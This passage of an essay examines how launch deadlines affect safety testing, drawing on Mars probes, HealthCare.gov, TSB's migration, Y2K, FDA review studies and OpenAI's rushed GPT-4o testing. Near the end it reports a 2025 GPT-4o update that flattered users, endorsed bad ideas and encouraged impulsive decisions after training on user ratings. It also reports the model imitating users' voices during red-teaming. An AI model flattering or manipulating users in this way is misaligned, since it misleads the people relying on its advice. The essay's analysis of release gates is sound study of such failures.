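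The role of the schedule is better documented for Deep Space 2, a pair of small probes that travelled with the lander and were designed to survive hitting the ground. The original plan included an impact test of the complete probe. Managers cancelled it because of cost and schedule, knowing this added risk. Both probes disappeared. Investigators found four plausible causes but could not determine which was responsible, so nobody knows whether the test would have saved the mission.

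### Waiting for the next window

NASA has twice chosen to miss a Mars launch window. Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, was due to launch in 2009, but the motors that moved its wheels and arm arrived late and engineers had not finished testing them. In December 2008, NASA postponed the launch to 2011, saying it would not lower its testing standards to meet the date. It estimated the extra cost at about $400 million.

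InSight, a lander built to study the interior of Mars, was due to launch in March 2016. Its main instrument, a seismometer, had to operate in a vacuum, but the container that held it kept leaking. After another leak appeared during a test in extreme cold in December 2015, NASA called off the launch. Engineers redesigned the container, and the delay added $153.8 million to a budget of $675 million.

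| Mission | Unfinished work | Decision | Cost of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | Leg test not repeated | Launched on time in 1999 | None | Lost |
| Deep Space 2 | Full impact test cancelled | Launched on time in 1999 | None | Both probes lost |
| Mars Science Laboratory | Motors late and not fully tested | Waited from 2009 to 2011 | About $400 million | Landed in 2012 |
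| InSight | Leaking instrument container | Waited from 2016 to 2018 | $153.8 million | Landed in 2018 |

The table is weaker evidence for waiting than it seems, because it contains only four missions, and two of them shared a rocket. It also leaves out missions that launched on time and succeeded, such as Mars Pathfinder, launched in 1996. If we count Pathfinder with Polar Lander, Curiosity and InSight, one of the four missions failed. Two of the four launched on time, so even if waiting made no difference, there would be a one-in-two chance that the failure would be one of those two.

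Mars Science Laboratory also cost far more than Polar Lander, eventually about $2.5 billion, and its engineers had learned from the earlier failures. We therefore can't tell from its success how much the additional two years helped.

The delays show that an organisation can choose to miss even a deadline set by the movement of the planets, if it is willing to pay for the delay. Delay is expensive because a project that needs six more months for repairs must still wait 26 months for the next launch window and keep its team together in the meantime.

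Managers of both delayed missions knew before launch that something was unfinished or broken, but Polar Lander's managers didn't know of any fault. Postponing its launch to 2001 would have helped only if engineers had used the time to repeat the leg test, which they could also have done before the original launch.

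## Software launched on a fixed date: HealthCare.gov, TSB and the year 2000

Engineers can do little for a spacecraft that fails after launch, but they can repair a website while people are using it. Managers of a late software project may therefore launch on the promised date and finish testing afterwards. The US government did this in 2013 with HealthCare.gov, a site for buying health insurance. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system after compressing its tests, and could not move them back to the old one. Programmers preparing for the year 2000 had a firmer deadline than either project and mostly met it.

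### A date that staff mistook for law

The Affordable Care Act of March 2010 required an insurance marketplace in every US state by 1 January 2014. The federal government had to run one for each state that did not build its own. The job went to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

HHS chose 1 October 2013, the day the site opened, in a March 2012 regulation to give people time to compare plans and insurers time to process their choices, according to GAO's *Healthcare.Gov* (2014). The act did not mention the date, but some staff and contractors thought it did, according to a case study by the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the department's internal watchdog. The study drew on interviews with 86 people and on thousands of documents.

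Politics made the date harder to move. Some officials feared that a late website would help opponents in Congress who were trying to repeal the act. CGI Federal, the main contractor, never asked for more time because the White House had publicly committed to October.

Officials could evidently change HealthCare.gov's dates when they wanted to. CMS leaders moved the launch from July to October while the project was at an early stage. They held no formal discussion of another delay in 2013, but after the launch went badly, the government gave people nine more days to sign up for coverage starting in January.

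### How the testing time disappeared

Under the original plan, CMS would approve the final design of the core system in June 2012 and confirm in March 2013 that it was ready to run. That allowed nine months for building and testing, with another six in reserve before the launch. A revised plan from April 2013 moved the design review to March 2013 and the readiness review to September. That left six months for building and testing, and at most a few weeks in reserve.

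The design was late because CMS kept changing what the site had to do. Work on the rules slowed while officials waited for the Supreme Court's June 2012 ruling on whether the act was constitutional. States took until early 2013 to decide whether they would use the federal site, so the builders didn't know until then how many people it had to serve. CMS was still defining requirements in mid-2013.

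CMS also tried to catch up by postponing the Spanish version, the site for small businesses and a tool for browsing plans. Two months before the launch, it added 60 people to the 51 already on the project. Some of those involved felt it was too late for newcomers to learn the work, as Brooks would have predicted.

The contracts required end-to-end testing, which checks that all the connected systems work together, from a customer's first click to the insurer's records, but this testing did not take place before the launch. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2015) reports that staff and contractors said they had run out of time, partly because requirements were unsettled and software arrived late. "You can't test what is not built," one contractor told the HHS Office of Inspector General.

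The tests that did happen were also poorly documented. GAO examined all 14 test plans for the core system and found that none had detailed criteria for passing or failing. In a sample of 83 individual tests, 58 had no record of whether the system had passed. In September 2013, an independent review counted 45 critical and 324 serious errors in the code and found no evidence that anyone was correcting them.

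CMS had two release gates, and neither stopped the launch. The first was a readiness review in September, but CMS held only part of it, so HealthCare.gov launched without the required check that the core system met its performance requirements. The second required a senior official to sign a statement accepting the system's security risks, normally backed by completed security tests. On 24 September the agency's chief information security officer objected that the core system had not been tested enough. Three days later the head of CMS signed a temporary authorisation, on condition that staff finish the tests within six months. The head of CMS was also responsible for launching on time, as NASA's administrator was in 2006.

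### Eighteen warnings

The HHS Office of Inspector General counted 18 detailed written warnings that CMS received about the project between July 2011 and July 2013. They did not all reach the same people. A technical adviser sent six reports in 2012 to the head of CMS and to the office in charge of policy. TurningPoint Global Solutions, which CMS had hired to check the work, wrote 11 highly critical reports that went only to technical staff. In spring 2013, the consulting firm McKinsey presented its findings only to senior officials. The deputy chief information officer, who led the technical work, said the technical staff had not known about the findings.

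McKinsey described HealthCare.gov's testing problem six months before it became public. The project's design, building and testing stages overlapped, it had too little time for end-to-end tests, and it planned to open at full volume on one day, according to AJMC's *Report Warned of HealthCare.gov Flaws Last Spring*. The consultants wanted the finished site tested and then opened gradually. A CMS spokesperson later called their review "part of a standard process to identify potential risks", according to Nextgov's *Consultants warned administration about flawed HealthCare.gov business plan* (2013).

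It is unclear how far up this warning went. The inspector general's study names only CMS officials. Newser's *Consultants Raised Red Flags Before ObamaCare Launch*, a summary of Washington Post reporting, also lists the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, and White House officials as present. This matters because Sebelius and the White House officials had more power than CMS to change a date the White House had promised.

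Over the summer, bad news became so common that people stopped reacting to it. Many staff also avoided raising the alarm, because they were busy and expected to succeed in the end. Some may have assumed that someone would postpone the launch at the last minute, as CMS had done in 2005 with a website for prescription drug insurance.

### Six customers on the first day

On 26 September, limited tests showed that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned. CMS asked its hosting company to double the capacity within 72 hours, and the company rented planes to bring in equipment. By 30 September, officials believed they had solved the problem.

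The next day, 250,000 people used HealthCare.gov at once, five times as many as expected. The site began to fail within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The first bottleneck was the system for creating accounts. Its builder later said it had not known that every visitor would have to go through that system. A realistic end-to-end test would probably have exposed this misunderstanding.

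Most of the repair took two months. The government appointed a new leader in late October and brought in engineers from technology companies, and CMS put one contractor in charge of coordinating the rest. The teams fixed the existing code instead of starting again. They also bought tools to monitor the site, because for a while they had often learned from CNN that it was down. The site was working about 43% of the time at the start of November and more than 90% by the end of the month. By the end of the first enrolment period in March 2014, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan through it.

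Direct evidence shows that the deadline led CMS to launch HealthCare.gov without full testing. GAO found that CMS knew about the problems and launched anyway to meet the deadline, and CMS officials agreed that urgency was why some faults remained. But the deadline doesn't explain why the work was so late. The HHS Office of Inspector General considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical failing.

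The repair took two months, so CMS might have succeeded by launching in December, which would still have allowed coverage to begin in January. But two more months under the old management might have achieved much less, because the repair team had outside experts, clear leadership and a quarter of a million users finding faults on the first day. For the second enrolment period, CMS tested extensively and held back features that weren't ready.

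### TSB plans backwards

TSB needed its deadline less than CMS did. The bank separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 and kept using Lloyds' computer systems under a contract that let it do so until 2024. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a version of its own system, Proteo, by the end of 2017, because it expected to benefit financially.

Two regulators later investigated and fined TSB, and both criticised how it had planned from the date. In "right-to-left" planning, managers start with the end date and fit the tasks into the time before it, while in "left-to-right" planning they estimate how long each task will take and work out the date from that. Planning backwards is a reasonable way to find the latest day each task can start. But if planners shorten their estimates until everything fits, they can't tell from the plan that the date is impossible.

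TSB's March 2016 plan set the main migration for 5 November 2017. The bank later produced a left-to-right version, which scheduled forward from the tasks instead of back from the end date, and an outside firm found that it covered the major activities, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022). The project ran late from the start, and in September 2017 TSB decided to replan. It admitted then that the November date had been "deliberately ambitious" and "based on very little information", and had served as a "forcing mechanism" to make staff and suppliers work quickly.

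The research on time pressure suggests that an ambitious date may well speed up building. TSB's mistake was to choose its next date in much the same way as the first. Nine days after deciding to replan, it announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018. The board approved the new plan almost a month later.

TSB gave testing a lot of attention in its new plan, but the project quickly fell behind again. The bank had meant to run most types of test one after another. To keep to the timetable, it ran some in parallel and changed the scope of others, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022). Running tests in parallel saves time but makes the results harder to trust. If programmers are still changing the software to fix faults found in another test, a test under heavy use is weak evidence of how the final version will cope.

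### The second data centre

The new system ran in two data centres that shared the work (an "active-active" configuration), so that if one failed, the other could carry on. TSB had planned to test both centres together under heavy use, but in the weeks before the move it accepted a proposal from SABIS, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, to test only one. Staff made this decision informally, did not document it and did not refer it to anyone more senior, because they saw it as purely technical.

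After the move, errors in how the two data centres were configured together cut customers off from the mobile app and internet banking. The Financial Conduct Authority thought the missing test would probably have found one such problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority said more cautiously that TSB had lost an opportunity to find some of these problems.

It is less clear that TSB dropped this test because of the deadline. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, the only risk TSB considered was that testing both centres would disrupt live services. The project was behind schedule and the move was weeks away, so time may also have influenced the decision, but the notices don't show that it did. The parallel testing is stronger evidence of schedule pressure at TSB, because both regulators link it to the timetable.

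### What the board did not ask

On 10 April 2018, TSB's board approved a formal notice to Lloyds that committed the bank to leaving. Testing continued until 17 April. The next day the board considered a 972-page document recommending the move. The memo on the load tests did not state that they had covered only one data centre, though the final test report did. TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April.

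TSB's directors could have asked months earlier why the first plan had failed and whether the second was realistic. The Financial Conduct Authority found that they had not sufficiently discussed or challenged either point. Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB commissioned to investigate, reached a similar conclusion in 2019. It found that the board had asked relevant questions but missed some "common sense challenges", and that TSB "went live with a system that was neither stable nor complete", as quoted in Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds*. TSB's chairman said the board disagreed with some of the findings (Williams, 2019, *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown*).

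Both regulators accept that TSB always intended to wait until it was ready, and the bank had already postponed the move once. It had a release gate, but some of the evidence given to the directors was weak. For example, SABIS confirmed in a letter that it was ready, but part of the letter described what it still expected to complete.

The consequences were worse because TSB could not switch its customers back to the Lloyds system. Lunn (2019) reported in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* that up to 1.9 million of TSB's roughly 5.2 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks, and that fraud attacks surged. TSB received 225,492 complaints in the first year and did not return to normal operation until December 2018. Lunn put the total cost at £330 million.

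In 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million. Without a discount for settling, the two fines would have totalled £69.5 million, according to the Bank of England. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failings in supervising the bank's outsourcing, as FX News Group's *UK regulator fines former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* reported.

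### The deadline nobody could move

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored a year as two digits, so 2000 and 1900 were both stored as 00. Programs that subtracted dates to calculate ages, loan payments or delivery times might produce nonsense after midnight on 31 December 1999, a deadline that no government or company could postpone.

Most critical systems were ready for the year 2000, and the faults that did appear were mostly minor. Large organisations had started preparing years ahead. Some programs handled future dates, such as the expiry dates of bank cards, so their faults appeared well before 2000 and served as early warnings. Managers listed their systems and repaired the most critical ones first. They could also test early by setting a computer's clock forward.

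Governments and large companies had outsiders verify many of the year 2000 repairs, so they did not have to rely on a programmer's word that a system was finished. In the United States, federal agencies had to report regularly, and a congressional subcommittee graded their progress. An agency that fell behind therefore faced embarrassment while it still had time to catch up. Agencies also had to finish their critical repairs months before the end of 1999, which left time for further testing and backup plans.

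People still disagree about whether this work was necessary. Sceptics point out that countries and small firms that did far less also had few serious failures, and conclude that much of the money was wasted. Defenders answer that those countries often depended less on old software, and that latecomers benefited from corrections suppliers had already made. Programmers had also found and fixed many date faults before they could do harm.

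Both sides are probably partly right. Repairing the old systems behind banking and government payments was easy to justify, but checking every minor device was not. Nobody can rerun the date change without the repairs, so the quiet New Year doesn't show how much of the work was needed. If the danger was smaller than people feared, the outcome is also weaker evidence that the programme's methods work.

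### Who could have stopped

| | HealthCare.gov | TSB | Year 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the date | HHS, by regulation, with White House backing | Sabadell first, then TSB | The calendar |
| When testing took place | No full end-to-end test before launch | Until the day before the board's decision | From well before the date |
| Who could stop the launch | CMS leaders, HHS and the White House | TSB's board | Nobody, though managers could switch off a faulty system |

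The year 2000 deadline was the firmest of the three and had the best testing, so a rigid deadline doesn't by itself ruin a test programme. When a date can't be moved, managers have a strong reason to start early and decide what matters most.

The year 2000 work was also easier to plan, because programmers were repairing existing systems and knew from the start what each one had to do on 1 January. A few months before the website's launch, CMS was still deciding what it should do. TSB was moving to a system that nobody had yet run at full scale. Starting early would have helped both projects, but CMS could not have tested features it had not yet defined.

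The people in charge at HealthCare.gov and TSB could have delayed their launches, unlike those preparing for the year 2000. To decide on a delay, they needed to know how much testing was missing. At CMS, which ran HealthCare.gov, the most detailed technical reviews did not go beyond the technical staff. At TSB, the people who dropped the test of the second data centre did not think dropping it was a risk worth reporting.

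## Drug reviews: measuring what a deadline does to safety decisions

HealthCare.gov and TSB's new system each launched once, so nobody can compare those launches with similar ones that had more time. Drug regulators make the same kind of decision hundreds of times, sometimes just before a deadline and sometimes not. Researchers can follow the approved drugs for years and count how many turned out to be more dangerous than the regulator had thought.

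A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains. The company first tests the drug on patients, usually for years, and then sends the results to the FDA, where doctors, statisticians and chemists check them. If the agency approves the drug, it also decides which illnesses the drug may treat, at what doses, and with what warnings on the label.

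### A deadline with money attached

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for drug reviews, and critics complained that approvals took too long. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying fees that the FDA could spend on more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted review targets of 12 months for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, one that promised a significant improvement or treated a condition with no satisfactory alternative. In 1997 Congress renewed the programme, and the standard target fell to ten months.

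The FDA could miss the date for any single drug, but it had to meet the dates for 90% of them or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that a drug already past its date no longer counted towards the 90% target, so the agency had less reason to hurry it.

They examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still waiting for a decision. With a six-month deadline, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and almost twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before the act, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. For standard drugs, the approval rate peaked in month 12 under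 the first deadline and in month 10 after the deadline changed. Because the peak moved with the deadline, there is little doubt that the deadline caused the bunching.

### Fifteen per cent against five

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the New England Journal of Medicine comparing drugs approved shortly before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. Severe safety problems later emerged in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others. A severe problem meant the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, which the FDA puts on the label of a drug with a significant risk of serious or life-threatening effects.

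The FDA objected that it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the target date. If so, there would be few other drugs to compare them with. But Carpenter's team put only 28% of drugs in the near-deadline group. The two accounts may differ because the FDA included later target dates for applications that went through more than one round of review.

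Carpenter published corrected figures that July, along with his raw data and a 151-page memo. He admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many of its own warnings. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new result for approvals between 1993 and 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15% had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

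That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At the lower rate, only four or five of the 88 near-deadline drugs would have had a severe problem. The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups' rates from nearly five to three, but the gap is still hard to explain by chance.

The 2012 reanalysis covered 337 drugs and defined "near the deadline" as the last two months before it. Carpenter and colleagues found that the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.92 times as high. These estimates are very imprecise, with standard errors that imply ranges of roughly 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Near-deadline drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts. Manufacturers discontinued particular forms of these drugs, such as one size of tablet, somewhat more often, but that difference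 was not statistically significant.

The withdrawal figure deserves the least weight. Withdrawals are rare, and *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* warns that factors other than a drug's safety can influence them. The reanalysis also covers many of the same drugs as the 2008 study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, a separate team (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) later followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. They counted withdrawals, new black-box warnings and FDA safety announcements, and found 1.9 times as many of these events among drugs approved near the deadline. Almost half the events were announcements, the mildest type, and only three were withdrawals.

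The main contrary result comes from FDA officials. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, studied 219 drugs from roughly the same years. They could not predict withdrawals or new black-box warnings from how close a drug's approval was to the FDA's target date (reported in Mezher 2017, *FDA Officials*). They concluded that reviewers probably could not have detected these dangers from the data available to them.

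| Study | Drugs | Near-deadline approvals compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, corrected | 314 | 15% had severe safety problems, against 5% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | 3.27 times the odds of a black-box warning, 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 | 1.9 times the rate of safety events |
| Schick and colleagues | 219 | No link found |

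Clark Nardinelli, one of the FDA team, had written the agency's letter disputing the 2008 study, so neither side was neutral. The FDA team found no link, but its sample contained only 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with new warnings, too few to rule out a doubling of the risk. Near-deadline approvals probably did have more safety problems, but the doubling that Downing and colleagues found is a more reliable estimate than the sevenfold difference in withdrawals.

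### December, month-ends and holidays

Regulators also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) that approvals rise in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays. Their 2020 working paper covers 3,312 American approvals and 4,871 from elsewhere, going back to 1980. If approvals were spread evenly, about 8% would fall in December. The share was 15% in the United States and 21% in the other places studied, which included the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea.

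Official review targets can't easily explain this pattern. Review periods differ between countries and start when the company applies. The FDA reports its output for a financial year that ends in September, so an unofficial yearly quota should produce a rush in September. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers want to finish pending work before a natural break. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere. In the week before Lunar New Year, they rose in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or Europe.

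The dates from outside the United States are less reliable. The researchers took them from a commercial database, using the first date on which it listed a drug as registered or launched. The company, rather than the regulator, usually decides when to launch a drug.

The researchers measured safety by counting reports of adverse effects from patients, doctors and manufacturers in the United States and the European Union. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. For drugs approved in the last ten days of a month, the increase was similar in the United States but only about 8% in Europe. The December difference remained when the researchers allowed for the number of American prescriptions, which matters because a drug attracts more reports when more people take it.

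### Were these simply harder drugs?

All these comparisons could mislead because a drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be waiting when the deadline arrives. If it later harms patients, the cause may be the drug itself, and a longer review might have made no difference.

Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs for similar diseases, adjusting for priority status, the number of existing drugs for the disease and the company's experience. They also matched drugs approved near the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. The association remained, but they accept that these methods cannot rule out unrecorded differences between the drugs.

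Two other comparisons are more persuasive. The drugs approved "at other times" include those that missed the deadline, which took even longer to review. If slow reviews were simply a sign of dangerous drugs, these late approvals should have had at least as many problems as the near-deadline ones. Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had spent a similar time in review before 1992, and again the near-deadline drugs had more problems. But monitoring of approved drugs has improved since 1992, which might explain part of that gap.

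Downing and colleagues found fewer than half as many safety events among drugs reviewed in under 200 days as among drugs with longer reviews. A short review is therefore not dangerous in itself, probably because reviewers can finish quickly when the evidence is clear. This suggests that the difficulty of a review affects its timing, as the sceptics suspect.

The deadline may also cause some of the selection. Suppose a reviewer wants another two months to question the company about a drug's effect on the liver, but the deadline is a week away. The reviewer can approve the drug, reject it or miss the deadline. If the deadline leads reviewers to approve some of these doubtful cases, it will add riskier drugs to the near-deadline group.

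Cohen and colleagues tested the same objection in several ways. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others in their chemistry or in how they worked, and they had not spent unusually long in review. To check whether companies timed risky applications to reach tired regulators at the end of the year, the researchers calculated when each American drug would have been approved if the FDA had met its target exactly. Drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than the rest, so the problem lay with drugs actually approved in December.

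Workload mattered too. In years when December's share of approvals was 9 percentage points higher, American drugs approved that month had about 10% more reports of adverse effects per drug. That fits with rushed reviews, although the pattern would be the same if many difficult drugs had run late in those years.

One result in the working paper's appendix is a reason for caution. The FDA has no reason to rush before Lunar New Year, and American approvals don't rise then. American drugs approved that week did not have clearly more reports in total, but they did have a statistically significant increase in reports of deaths and other serious effects. Something other than a rush must have caused that increase, perhaps chance in a small group of drugs, and it could also have inflated some of the other estimates. The Thanksgiving estimate, more than twice the usual number of reports, is also suspiciously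 large.

If rushed reviews cause harm, they most likely do so through the drug's label, because reviewers settle its wording near the end. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, FDA staff worried that deadlines led them to rush this step and left less time to consult outside experts. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before a committee of such experts. The evidence that this was especially true just before the deadline is weaker, because the result was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

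A hurried reviewer might correctly approve a useful drug but recommend too high a dose or leave out a warning about a dangerous combination with another medicine. The FDA would then have to add the warning later. This would explain why extra time could help even when the drug deserved approval.

### What earlier access is worth

Patients also suffer when a good drug arrives late. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) argues in general terms that faster approval can save lives. If a drug prevents 1,200 deaths a year, each month of delay results in about 100 deaths that the drug would have prevented.

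Not all of the 14 months saved came from the deadline, since the fees also paid for more reviewers. The harm found in these studies comes from the last few weeks before the date, so the FDA could have kept most of the gain in speed while allowing difficult drugs a little longer. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the agency began in 2008 to follow the target dates less strictly.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. The low figure is based on 77 drugs approved each December and about 1,200 reports of adverse effects for a typical drug. A 20% increase gives about 18,500 extra reports, and 7.6% of American reports involve a death. But a report doesn't prove that the drug killed the patient, and the calculation assumes that rushing caused the whole 20%. Many adverse effects also go unreported,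 which would raise the true number. The estimate is rough, and neither Cohen's team nor Carpenter's measured the lives that earlier approval saved.

Cohen and colleagues accept that a laxer review could do more good than harm if regulators are generally too cautious, but it would still be odd to relax standards only in December. They suggest limiting monthly approvals to twice the recent average, or reviewing rushed approvals again in January before the drugs go on sale. Both ideas would delay some useful drugs, but only by weeks.

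### From drug reviews to AI tests

The drug studies make it more plausible that deadlines can harm safety decisions in AI, because some of the pressures are the same. A missed deadline is obvious immediately, but when a drug in Downing and colleagues' study had a safety event, the first one typically came about four years after approval. Haste could also harm the final checks on an AI model's safeguards and its system card, as it seems to have harmed drug labels. The December results suggest that staff may hurry before a holiday even without an announced launch date.

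The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI. The FDA's review period starts after the company has finished its main trials, so the deadline shortens the time for judging the evidence but not for collecting it. A late AI project can lose time for both, which may make the damage worse. New drugs also go to patients who are already ill and accept some risk, and the harm from a bad drug label differs greatly from the harm from a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack.

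The FDA can also meet its deadline by rejecting a drug. Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection before the deadline often just sends the work back to the company, with little risk to the agency's reputation. An AI developer can meet its launch date only by launching, and most external evaluators have no power to block the launch.

Researchers could in principle repeat the drug studies on AI models. For each release, they would need to know when the developer had planned to launch, how long its testers had and what harm the model later did. They would also need enough comparable releases to separate the effect of rushed testing from the risk of the model itself.

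## Two OpenAI releases: GPT-4o kept its date, GPT-6.1 Astra was withdrawn

AI developers rarely disclose when they planned to launch a model or how long its testers had. Some of this information is public for two OpenAI models. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on schedule in May 2024 after fitting its tests for catastrophic risk into one week. In September 2026, it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the planned launch because the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests.

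### A week of tests for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which handles speech and images as well as text, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI rated a model's risk with safeguards in place as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and could release the model only if no rating was above medium.

Most of what outsiders know about those tests comes from a Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the testing said some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet a May launch date set by its leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. They spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

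A representative of the team responsible for the tests, also anonymous, confirmed that they were done within one week. He thought this was long enough, but he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team did not want to repeat the experience. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

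The representative foresaw the problem and raised it in April with OpenAI's leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders on risk, that it would have little time to study the results.

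The fallback was a good idea because it let OpenAI reject the new version and still keep the date, but it could only help if testers recognised a danger within the week. The party is weaker evidence of deadline pressure than the preparations, because any large launch needs some planning in advance. The preparations show that OpenAI was fitting the tests around the date by April, before the team had the finished model.

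| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | Outside testers start work on early versions |
| April | OpenAI's leaders agree on the fallback plan |
| Before the launch | The team runs the catastrophic-risk tests in one week |
| 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| Late June | The main round of outside testing ends |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card |

The outside testers were red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked in four phases. They continued for about six weeks after the launch.

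The late testing was not as bad as it looks, because at least some of it came before the public could use the features being tested. OpenAI held back some of the model's audio and video features in May to continue its safety work, and in the fourth phase red-teamers tested voice conversations through the iPhone app. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unexpectedly began imitating the user's own voice, and OpenAI added a filter that cuts off any voice it has not approved. The system card does not date the four phases, so it is unclear how much red-teaming of the text and image features was complete by 13 May.

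OpenAI's delay in publishing the system card is harder to excuse. GPT-4o had passed its safety tests, with three ratings of low and a borderline medium for its ability to persuade people, but the public had to wait 87 days after the launch to see the evidence.

The launch date almost certainly shortened the tests. It is much less clear whether this made GPT-4o more dangerous, because staff had expected it to pass and a second week of testing might have changed nothing. Two former employees described a wider problem. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the long-term risks of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so his account concerns OpenAI's earlier habits.

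### The day before Google's event

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward to get ahead of Google, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week as a result. Several lawsuits filed that November make much the same claim. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death.

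The allegation goes well beyond the newspaper account, in which staff complained about a tight date but did not mention Google or a plan for months of tests. Launching one day before a rival's event looks deliberate, but OpenAI could have chosen that date from the start, without ever planning a later one. Internal schedules could settle this by showing how much testing OpenAI had planned before it fixed the date.

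Even if the families are right about the date, more time would probably not have exposed the danger they describe unless OpenAI had used it for a different kind of test. The Preparedness Framework covered risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, while the lawsuits concern how a chatbot treats a vulnerable person over weeks or months of conversation.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's next well-known problem with GPT-4o was not obviously caused by a deadline. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update that made the model flatter people, endorse bad ideas and encourage angry or impulsive decisions. Users noticed quickly, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

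OpenAI explained in May that it had changed several parts of the training at once, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in the standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test that measured flattery, and it chose to release the update based on the favourable results despite the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even without a numerical score.

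A weak release gate is enough to explain this failure. OpenAI does not mention a deadline in its account, and a routine improvement to an existing product could have waited a week without much loss. A habit of frequent updates may have made staff less willing to stop one, but that is a guess. The expert testers had already noticed the problem, so OpenAI needed a rule for acting on their doubts more than it needed extra testing time. Similarly, Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues raised objections the night before Challenger's launch, but these did not stop it.

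The consequences were also easier to reverse than at TSB, because OpenAI still had the old version of GPT-4o and could restore it within days. Easy reversal is a reasonable argument for lighter testing of small updates, but restoring an old version doesn't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed.

### The summer of 2026

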